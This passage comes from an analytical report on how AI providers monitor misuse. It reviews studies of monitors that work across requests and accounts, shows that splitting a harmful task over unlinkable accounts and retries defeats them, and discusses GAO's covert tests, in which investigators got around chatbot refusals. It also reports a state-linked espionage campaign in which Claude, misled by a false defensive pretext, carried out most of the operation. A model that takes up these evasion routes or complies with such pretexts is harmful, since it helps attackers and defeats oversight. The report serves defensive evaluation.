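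A provider could use the Qwen3 result to argue that its model adds no risk of its own, but the argument would have to be specific to the model and the task. GPT-5 might add nothing on a 50-question biology test and still help with a long programming project, and a newer model might provide information that no open-weight model can. The provider would need to repeat the comparison for each major release, using the best open-weight models available at the time.

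## What does monitoring across requests add, and where does it stop?

Monitoring across requests can catch misuse that no single message reveals. In published tests, monitors that combine requests detect tasks split across several requests more often than monitors that don't. But this monitoring depends on the provider knowing which requests belong together. If one person uses several accounts that the provider can't connect, their activity may look exactly like that of several unrelated, harmless users.

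### From one conversation to several companies

Suppose someone needs answers to five questions, each of which the provider would allow because harmless users ask it too. If the person asks all five in one chat, a monitor that covers whole conversations processes the questions and answers in order and can assess where the chat is heading. It cannot link that chat to a new one the person opens.

A monitor that follows the account can join those chats together. This works well for a private subscriber, but some accounts serve many people. A company that builds an app on a provider's model may send thousands of its customers' questions through one account. A monitor that combines these questions could find a dangerous combination that no one person has put together.

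A provider can also try to link accounts using payment details, devices, network addresses, timing or similar wording. It may then notice that one person has opened three accounts, but it may also mistake two chemistry students for one person because they share a university network and have the same homework.

If the person asks one company's model three of the questions and another's the other two, neither company has the full set. The companies would have to share information to see all five, and even then they would not see questions the person asked an open-weight model on their own computer.

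A monitor that combines more requests has more evidence, but it also mixes in more requests from unrelated users. A detection rate therefore means little unless the provider also reports which requests the monitor grouped together and which harmless traffic it had to avoid flagging.

### What published monitors catch

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from researchers at Oxford, compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The detection rates given earlier ranged from 78%, for a set-up that judged only the agent's latest message, to 96%, for one that read the whole conversation so far. To reach those rates, each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is generous when harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

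The monitors were much worse at flagging a task at the right moment. In each harmful transcript, the researchers marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the point where it carried out the overall aim. The best set-up placed its first flag inside that stretch in only about half of the split tasks. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but acting on it means interrupting people on less evidence.

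The researchers also tested the monitors on versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the underlying models still flagged 28% to 48% of these, even when instructed to judge only what the agent did. A provider might want some of those flags, since a refused attempt still reveals something about the user, but each one may also lead a human reviewer to read a private conversation in which nothing harmful happened. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. The researchers also caution that good scores on the benchmark don't show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate adversary.

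Other teams have tried to improve the timing. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, designed a monitor that looks for the earliest turn at which the next answer, combined with the rest of the conversation, would give the user enough to carry out a harmful act. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends that providers of models that illustrate stories keep a user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new picture.

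Such a monitor's false-block rate can depend heavily on how its developers set the threshold. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one detector flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample when the researchers set its threshold on one dataset, but none of about 1,000 when they set it on another. A second detector flagged 12% or 20%, depending on which version of the second dataset they used. A provider that tunes its monitor on test data could therefore badly misjudge how the monitor will treat real customers.

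Each of these monitors follows a single conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works across accounts. It first gives each new request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would. It then converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clusters it with similar conversations from other users. If a request is suspicious enough, or if its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious material from different sessions, a language model compares the most relevant conversations to determine whether they form one campaign. Few requests need this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

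The team hid split-up hacking exercises in a stream of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the exercises and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught 75% with a similar rate of wrongful refusals. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%. Both wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200.

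Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. They had six people who fully understood how the monitor worked attack it for two months. The testers found ways to delay its review. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms, so the team revised the design. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different user names. That is a practical reason to compare accounts even if few people ever try capability assembly. The team says the monitor does not solve misuse spread over many accounts. Davis Brown reached a similar conclusion about an earlier cross-account monitor in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*,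 the 2025 study of questions that models refuse.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the provider has no usable account information. They trained a small model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when the requests appear to have little in common. If a new request nearly repeats one the system has already judged, it gets the same verdict. Otherwise, the system blocks it if it lands close enough to an earlier request. On average, the first block came at the second or third request of a harmful series, so the person had already received one or two answers.

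These results are hard to compare because the monitors joined different things and counted different units:

| Monitor | What it joins | Misuse caught | Harmless traffic flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-conversation set-up in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | One conversation | 96% of split tasks | Up to 10% of transcripts |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | Similar conversations across accounts | 81–87% of campaigns | 2.4–3.1% of conversations |
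| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | Similar conversations across accounts | 66% of campaigns | 1.5% of conversations |
| TwinGate, by Sun and colleagues | All requests, without account data | Over 76% of harmful aims | Under 0.2% of requests |

TwinGate appears to be the best at leaving harmless users alone. But its false-alarm rate is per request, and a conversation can contain many requests. Its harmless traffic also came largely from general collections of instructions, such as coding exercises and everyday questions. Harmless users are hardest to distinguish from attackers when they have a good reason to want the same pieces, and a test needs many such users to show whether the monitor can tell the two apart.

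### One record, two possible worlds

Bowen Sun, who led the TwinGate study, later examined that problem in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an August 2026 preprint. He and a partly different team first worked out how well an ideal monitor could do, then tested existing methods.

Their ideal provider has the text of every request it has received, in order, and knows everything its records can show about which accounts belong together. It has unlimited computing power and may even know which piece of a harmful task each answer would supply. It must allow or block each request before sending the answer. It doesn't know which requests will come later or what people do with its answers.

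The researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of group. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is whoever can put a set of answers together. Harm depends on the coalition, but the provider can observe only the linkable groups. The two often coincide, but one person with three unconnected accounts is one coalition with three linkable groups. An account shared by a large office is one linkable group that may contain many coalitions.

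Suppose three apparently unconnected accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. They might belong to three programmers at different firms who each need one part for ordinary work, or to one person who combines the parts at home. If the wording, accounts and times are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical, so any rule it follows will produce the same decisions. It can either allow all three requests, which helps the attacker in the second case, or block at least one, which obstructs an honest programmer in the first.

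More analysis of the same records can't resolve this. Summaries, suspicion scores and drafts of the model's answer are all derived from the requests, so they too would be the same in both worlds. Checking a draft can still be worthwhile, because the provider may be able to remove something dangerous from it, but the provider can't tell from the draft who will combine it with what.

Real records often contain hints, such as three accounts opened within an hour, and the ideal provider can use them. How much they help depends on whether harmless users who want the same parts look different from the attacker in the records. If those users return under familiar accounts and the attacker arrives under new ones, the provider can refuse newcomers one necessary part of each task. In the researchers' data, this rule stopped every attack that got only one attempt and blocked about 0.8% of harmless requests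 for the same parts. When the harmless users also arrived under new accounts, the same protection required blocking 17.5% of those harmless requests.

Retries make the provider's position much worse. When nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker from harmless users, the largest share of attacks that the provider can be sure of stopping, whichever task the attacker chooses, is:

β / (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)β])

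Here β is the share of harmless requests for the protected parts that the provider blocks, and *R* is the number of attempts that anyone can make at each part. *d* is the sum, across all tasks, of the share of harmless requests that go to each task's least-requested part, counted before any retries. In one set of the researchers' simulations, *d* was about 5%. A provider that blocks 1% of the harmless requests can then stop at most 20% of attacks if everyone gets one attempt, 10% with two attempts, 4% with five and about 1% with sixteen.

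### Ten policies and 11,393 harmless requests

To test practical methods, the researchers used 91 of the harmful programming tasks that a protected model had completed piece by piece. For each of the 365 parts these tasks needed, they generated requests for the same function in an innocent setting and kept only those whose answers passed the same software tests. This produced 11,393 matched harmless requests. They also had 1.5 million ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks.

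They then ran the same traffic many times, changing only which of the matched requests belonged to the attacker. The monitor's input stayed the same, so it couldn't succeed by learning how attackers phrase their requests. To count as usable, it could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

The researchers compared ten policies. One was a baseline that blocked nothing, and two evaluated each request separately. Six used the history of requests, including adapted versions of TwinGate and of the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues. The tenth used an exact list of which request supplied which part, which no real provider has. None gave robust protection within both caps. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

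TwinGate's result shows how much the choice of harmless traffic matters. It blocked none of the attacks when kept within both caps. At settings that met only the 1% cap on matched requests, it blocked 43% to 63% of the unrelated traffic.

The most useful comparison is between policies that know different things. These figures are for a single attempt in the main test:

| What the policy knows | Attacks stopped | Matched harmless requests blocked |
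|---|---|---|
| The text of the requests, with a running summary of earlier ones | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Exactly which part each answer supplies, counted separately for each linkable group | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly which part each answer supplies, counted across all users | 100% | 22.3% |
| Who will combine the answers | 100% | 0% |

The first row is the best practical monitor that stayed within the caps. The second and third rows assume perfect understanding of every request, but the provider must still either stop nobody or block more than a fifth of the honest users who want the same parts. The last row is an imaginary monitor that the researchers used as a reference point. It stops every attack with no false blocks because it has information about who will pool the answers. Better language understanding will improve real monitors, but it can't provide that information.

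### How far the result carries

The study is a preprint, and its traffic is artificial. Public datasets don't show how often people pool answers from separate accounts or how reliably providers can link those accounts, so the researchers had to assume both. All the tasks involve code. The harmless requests also shared a 162-character opening that the attacker's original requests lacked. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters, so they missed the relevant part of most harmless requests. When the researchers removed the opening, the monitors' scores no longer separated the two sources of requests. The flaw therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, but it is still a reason to replicate the study.

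The adapted monitors were also at a disadvantage because the researchers gave them only requests and account data, while some of the original designs also check the model's answers or an agent's tool use. The test covered decisions made within seconds, but a provider can investigate an account a week later and close it. That won't take back the answers already given, but it may end a project that still has months to run.

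The caps are a policy choice, and a provider might reasonably accept blocking 22.3% of the harmless requests for the same parts when those parts are a few steps towards a mass-casualty weapon, even though most of the people affected would work in one field. Monitors also did better when few harmless users wanted the same parts. With one matched harmless request for each of the attacker's, the best monitor within the caps stopped about 60% of first attempts on unfamiliar tasks, but only 16% if the attacker could make up to five attempts. The result is therefore most discouraging for common programming work and probably less so for specialised biology.

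The study also assumes that an attacker can get a new, unconnected identity without effort or expense. In practice, it may require another phone number or payment card. It is unknown how much such requirements matter, but a provider could change them. The researchers conclude that monitoring across requests needs evidence or constraints from outside the request records, and they suggest several kinds.

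One remedy is to identify users more reliably. If a provider can connect a person's accounts, the linkable group and the access coalition nearly coincide, and the favourable results for monitors that can see the whole history apply again. Providers can also use identity checks to decide who gets access at all. Another remedy is to make new identities harder to obtain, by requiring payment, a waiting period or a reputation that takes time to build. This limits *R* in the formula above, because an attacker who has to wait a month after each block can't make sixteen attempts at every part.

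A provider can also control how people use the answers. It might run a program on its own servers and return only the result, so the customer never has the program to combine with anything else. The provider would then also see what the program does, which is evidence beyond the request itself. This suits software better than biology, where the answer is usually advice that a person can use elsewhere.

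Each of these measures makes a service less convenient or less open, and some determined people will still get around them. A provider that claims its monitoring works should therefore say what it groups together and why that grouping matches the people who share answers. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, it should also report what happens after a block and how its results change when people retry or use new identities.

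### The price in privacy

A monitor that works across requests must keep a record of what users have typed, and most of that record comes from innocent people. The Oxford benchmark paper calls such a monitor a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions and treats its false alarms as both an ethical and a technical question.

How long the provider keeps its logs limits what the monitor can find. If the group in the earlier chemistry scenario asks ten relevant questions evenly spread over five months, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will never hold more than two or three of them at once. Keeping the logs for a year would preserve all ten, but the provider would also hold a year of other users' conversations about their medical worries, legal problems and business plans. Keeping logs longer would also help little if the ten questions came from accounts that the provider couldn't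 connect.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or answers after replying. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to insist on this. A classifier can still check each exchange as it passes, but the provider no longer has the history that cross-request monitoring needs. The provider could negotiate an exception for exchanges that a filter flags. That would help it find repeated prohibited requests, but not capability assembly, which uses requests that raise no flag. The provider could instead keep its most sensitive capabilities out of these contracts, or require the customer, who knows its own staff, to do the monitoring and report serious cases.

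EU data protection law makes long retention difficult but doesn't forbid monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to requests that a provider can trace to a person, and the AI Act leaves it in force. A company must collect data for a specific purpose, use no more than that purpose requires and keep the data no longer than necessary, though the GDPR sets no fixed time limit. A provider could probably argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing serious misuse, but it would have to weigh that interest against its users' rights. The argument is stronger for monitoring limited to signs of weapons work than for an indefinite archive of every chat.

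The provider could also point to its duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risks. But neither the Act nor the Code requires it to log every conversation, so it would still have to show why a less intrusive safeguard wouldn't be enough. Under privacy law, a provider that can't show that six months of logs catch more misuse than one month will have trouble justifying the other five. Chats also contain details about health, religion and sexuality, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Closing the account of someone who depends on it for work might be one, so human review may be needed for legal reasons as well as to correct mistakes.

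Technical measures can reduce how much a provider stores or how many people read it. TwinGate compares requests as lists of numbers, so it can work without an archive of readable text. But the numbers may still reveal a good deal about the original words, and a provider will need the words themselves to investigate a block. The monitor by Brown and colleagues is more intrusive. It keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster and shows them to a language model when a similar request arrives, so one user's conversation can become part of the evidence about another.

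Providers can also study patterns of use without looking at individuals. Anthropic's Clio, described by its researchers in 2024, groups conversations by subject so that analysts can see broad trends without reading the chats. This fits the Code's suggestion that providers analyse their logs in ways that protect privacy. Clio could show, for example, that many people have begun asking about an unusual laboratory technique. But because it is designed to hide individuals, it is poorly suited to stopping a particular person. Brown and colleagues also consider its method, repeatedly clustering all past conversations, too slow and expensive for live monitoring.

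Privacy-preserving credentials might do more against unconnected accounts. With a suitable design, a person could prove that they hold one of a limited number of credentials without revealing their name. A provider could then limit how many new accounts each person can open without keeping more of their conversations. Part of the difficulty would move to whoever issues the credentials, who would have to prevent people from buying or borrowing them.

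### Sharing signals between providers

Even a provider with excellent monitoring cannot see what its users ask elsewhere. Companies have begun to share some information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to do so, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

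The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, threats, including people who try to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving their safeguards and misuse detection. In an undated progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which can serve good or bad ends. It plans to try sharing with other developers of advanced models.

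The case for sharing jailbreaks is strong. Attackers can easily share them, and defenders benefit from doing the same because a company can test its own model against a method that another company's staff discovered. A description of the method need not identify any customer. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures, and outsiders can't check the claim.

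However, jailbreak reports do little about capability assembly. Someone who asks two companies' models permissible questions has manipulated neither model, so the categories in the agreement may not cover this behavior. To notice the combination, the companies would have to share information about particular users or their requests, perhaps in coded form. This could show who holds which answers, and could also stop someone banned by one company for serious misuse from moving to a competitor.

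If companies share account warnings, a mistake at one could lead all the others to block the same person. Suppose they share 10,000 warnings after human review, and 90% are correct. The other 1,000 warnings might concern toxicologists, security researchers or novelists, who could each lose access to every major model at once and might never learn which company had made the mistake. Each company would also need a legal basis under the GDPR for sending or receiving the data, and sharing would be harder to justify as necessary than keeping the data for its own security.

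Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to be cautious about sharing warnings. A warning can reveal a weakness to a competitor, and an agreement among large firms to refuse the same customers could raise questions under competition law. The Forum says it designed its arrangements to comply with antitrust rules and protect intellectual property. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or liability, and that vague rules can leave recipients with too many low-value reports. It therefore argues that taking part in voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report to regulators. The Forum has an interest in narrow duties because it represents companies that would have to file such reports, but its concern that companies would share less is plausible.

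Companies could share information in stages, starting with jailbreaks and general patterns of misuse, which they can exchange now with little risk to users. They have much less justification for sharing warnings about individual customers, except perhaps in a few very serious cases that a person has reviewed and the customer can contest. Even complete sharing among the Forum's members would leave out non-members such as xAI and DeepSeek.

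## What do recorded misuse and trials with people show?

In real cases and trials with people, unlike in most of the tests described so far, someone tries to use what the model provides. The recorded cases show that determined people get past filters and sometimes do damage with the help they get, but not how often this happens. The largest published laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from the AI models of mid-2025, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. Companies have since released much more capable models.

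### Four covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested whether a malicious person could use Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to plan an attack. GAO released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

GAO worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and didn't disclose which chatbot produced which result. The investigators triggered safeguards, including refusals, on all four chatbots but got around them with common techniques. They obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

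The investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology. They checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled. GAO judged the plans largely viable but said that the success of a real attack would also depend on other circumstances.

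GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were run at one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare chatbots. Even if the four tests had been independent attempts at the same task, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%.

Neither scenario involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the strict classifiers that companies built for those subjects probably had little effect. The tests are better evidence about the ordinary safeguards on other subjects than about those classifiers.

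### What the companies replied

Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift because it had not compared the chatbots with other sources of information, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. On its summary page, GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but said the chatbots had turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". The figure of hours comes from the tests, but GAO did not time anyone doing the same work without a chatbot, which weakens the claim.

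OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. It also reviewed 325 of the responses and found that three fell short of its policies. When OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra, the newer model refused the prompts that had led to those three. GAO did not verify OpenAI's check.

By OpenAI's count, its policies allowed more than 99% of the answers it reviewed, but GAO maintained that ChatGPT had still provided information that someone could use in an attack. The three answers that broke the policies may have contained all the useful information, or the investigators may have combined permitted answers or supplied much of the plan themselves. GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether this was capability assembly or whether the safeguards simply missed a few bad answers.

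Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it adjusts its moderation to each account's risk profile and that GAO's accounts counted as lower-risk. A company that uses account information to decide how strictly to filter can therefore be too lenient when it misjudges an account.

The companies' reactions to the accounts may matter more than the individual misses. In a GAO video interview quoted by FedScoop, the agency's Kevin Walsh said that, by one company's breakdown of more than 300 GAO prompts, the model had given harmless answers to about a third, refused a third and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. A monitor of whole accounts should notice roughly a hundred refusals in one project about attacks. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of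 chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether they did so for safety or in error.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of real misuse, an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic said the group succeeded in only a small number of cases.

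The attackers presented the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. Claude carried out individual tasks that looked routine and did not reveal their real purpose. This case is the strongest real-world evidence that a harmful project can consist of acceptable requests. Because the attackers lied about their purpose, better checks on who they were might have helped even if every request had stayed the same.

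Anthropic wrote that it detected "suspicious activity" in mid-September 2025 and that a later investigation established what it was. The phrase could refer to requests that a classifier flagged, an unusual pattern of use or something else, though a pattern of use seems more likely because the model had been answering the individual requests. The live safeguards didn't prevent the campaign, and the company's investigators worked out its extent afterwards.

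A later study by Anthropic also suggests that single requests are of limited use in identifying serious attackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), the company examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by developing malware.

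The November 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although some medium-risk actors had used a comparable number of techniques. The campaign differed in how the attackers used an AI agent to coordinate the techniques. The researchers expect the code and tools built around a model to become a better sign of risk than individual prompts. Requests still contain useful evidence, because the researchers also found that the highest-risk actors differed in which techniques they asked for.

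### Patterns across thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a broader set of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, involving suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others.

The clearest example of misuse that a request filter can't stop is illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic found more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026, from over 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent. Anthropic attributed them to people linked to Alibaba, who allegedly wanted to improve its Qwen models.

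One answer is of little use for this purpose, and the request for it may be harmless. The harm comes from collecting millions of answers, so a provider has to look for it in account behaviour. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 43,000 exchanges, or roughly 470 a day. The case shows that a provider can connect thousands of accounts when they produce that much traffic, but someone who needs fifty answers about a laboratory procedure leaves far less activity to detect.

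The biology cases were more ambiguous. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* describes five, including one in which a user wanted help with a grant application for research that might make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Scientists do such work to understand diseases and develop treatments, so the request alone can't establish bad intent. Anthropic said its safeguards on older models such as Opus 4 were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. It has since restricted a much wider range of biology questions on its newest models.

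Some attackers spread their work over several providers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which is based on industry reports, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used multiple commercial AI services and compromised several devices with stolen passwords. Even a provider that monitored the attacker's whole account could have seen only part of this activity.

### Why these cases don't give a miss rate

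Threat reports don't record the total amount of misuse, so they can't be used to calculate the share that providers miss. Suppose a provider finds 100 people misusing its model and publishes those cases. If 10 others went unnoticed, it missed about 9% of all misusers, and if 900 did, it missed 90%, but the published cases would be the same.

The published cases were also selected. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it found. The 832 accounts were those with enough detail to analyze thoroughly, and Anthropic banned others during the same period. OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, but they too can describe only the misuse they have noticed.

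Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of medium- and high-risk actors among the 832 cases rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Anthropic reads this as growth in serious misuse, which is plausible, but its investigators may also have become better at recognising serious cases.

Threat reports can also make filters look worse than they are, because the reports leave out many of the filters' successes as well as the failures nobody noticed. If a filter refuses a novice's first three requests and the person gives up, investigators have no operation to describe.

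Only one of the misuse cases in the September report, a case of distillation, involved the Fable or Mythos models. This might mean that the stronger safeguards on those models work. It might also be because fewer people have access to some of them, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, or because misuse of them is harder to detect.

A provider could estimate how many misusers it has missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose a review of accounts finds 60 misusers, outside tips identify 40, and 12 people appear on both lists. The tips identified 12 of the 60, or a fifth. If they also identified a fifth of all misusers, there would be 200 in total, and the provider would have missed 112. Biologists use this method to count wild animals. The estimate is too low if the review and the tips tend to find the same careless people, as they probably would here.

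Covert tests avoid this difficulty because the testers know how many attempts they made. GAO's exercise was far too small to provide a rate, but a larger series of similar tests could.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure what people achieve with a model's answers, which even a perfect record of requests would not show, by giving some people the model, withholding it from others and comparing how they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

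Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model how a virus is produced from a known genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

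The main measure was how many people completed the process's three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person in the AI group had completed them, the rates would have been almost equal.

The researchers could not say much about the size of any effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

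The trial was less precise than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was much harder for novices than they expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured the AI group. Of its members, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of those steps, although this didn't consistently lead to more finished tasks.

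Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for the central sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 100 similar novices tried the sequence, about seven would finish without AI and an estimated nine would finish with it, with a plausible range from five to 15. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

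The participants' experiences may explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. The models often made mistakes in the task of analysing DNA sequences, and a novice might not notice them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

### What the trial can support

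Participants used models without safety classifiers, so Hong and colleagues measured how much help a filter could withhold, not how well a filter works. That help was probably modest in their setting, which supports OpenAI's view that practical laboratory skill is a major obstacle. Of the 77 people with unfiltered access to the best models of the time, 73 failed to complete the central tasks within eight weeks.

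The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. A filter on those models may still have been useful, because the trial can't exclude a doubling of a small success rate, and a provider trying to prevent a mass-casualty attack has to care about that possibility. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. A novice outside the trial would face those obstacles, and nobody knows how much a model would help with them.

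The result applies even less to people with training, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model might speed up an expert's work while barely helping a beginner. Anthropic's uncertainty about Sonnet 5 concerned people with training.

The most serious limitation is the models' age. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. Earlier public studies mostly tested written plans or the search for information,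 and the few laboratory studies were brief or had at most ten participants.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that supplied the models, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on its advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

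### When an open-weight model would do

A filter on a hosted model can't reduce what someone can do if an open-weight model would serve them just as well. How much the filter matters therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at roughly four to eight months.

If that estimate still holds, open-weight models caught up in the first half of 2026 with the models used in the laboratory trial. In that case, a filter on Astra or Fable 5.2 can reduce only the help those models give beyond what open-weight models offer, and no published laboratory trial has measured that extra help with novices. By the same estimate, open-weight models would match Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and May 2027.

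The lag on a particular task may be shorter or longer than the average. On the 2025 biology benchmark by Brown and colleagues, an open-weight Qwen3 model did as well alone as with GPT-5's help, so there was no measurable lag on those questions. The lag could be longer for a cyber operation in which an agent has to work for hours without losing track. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, which hinders a novice who doesn't know how to rent a server much more than it hinders a state-backed group.

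The recorded cases suggest that hosted models still had some advantage over open-weight ones. GTG-1002 could presumably have run an open-weight model, yet it used Claude and risked discovery. Claude may have been more capable, or just cheaper or easier to use. Anthropic can't see what the group did with other models, so its account doesn't show that Claude was essential.

The distillation case is further evidence of a gap, since people are unlikely to open thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model no better than their own. Successful copying would also shorten the lag, because an open-weight model trained on a hosted model's answers may gain some of the hosted model's abilities without the filters. A provider that relies on its filters therefore also needs to detect large-scale copying, which checking each request separately is unlikely to reveal.

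A regulator can express the value of a filter as the amount by which it lowers a person's chance of success. Let *H* be the chance with the hosted model and no filter, *F* the chance with the filter in place, and *O* the chance with the best open-weight model alone. The person will use whichever available option works better, so the filter lowers the chance of success by:

*H* − max(*F*, *O*)

These invented figures show how the result can change:

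| Situation | *H* | *F* | *O* | Reduction due to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter works and open-weight models are far behind | 80% | 35% | 30% | 45 points |
| The filter works but open-weight models have nearly caught up | 80% | 35% | 75% | 5 points |
| Open-weight models are far behind but people can assemble permissible answers | 80% | 70% | 30% | 10 points |

The filter might block the same share of prohibited requests in all three situations. To measure *F* properly, testers also need to pair the hosted model with an open-weight one, because two models together could do more than either alone in the experiments on capability assembly.

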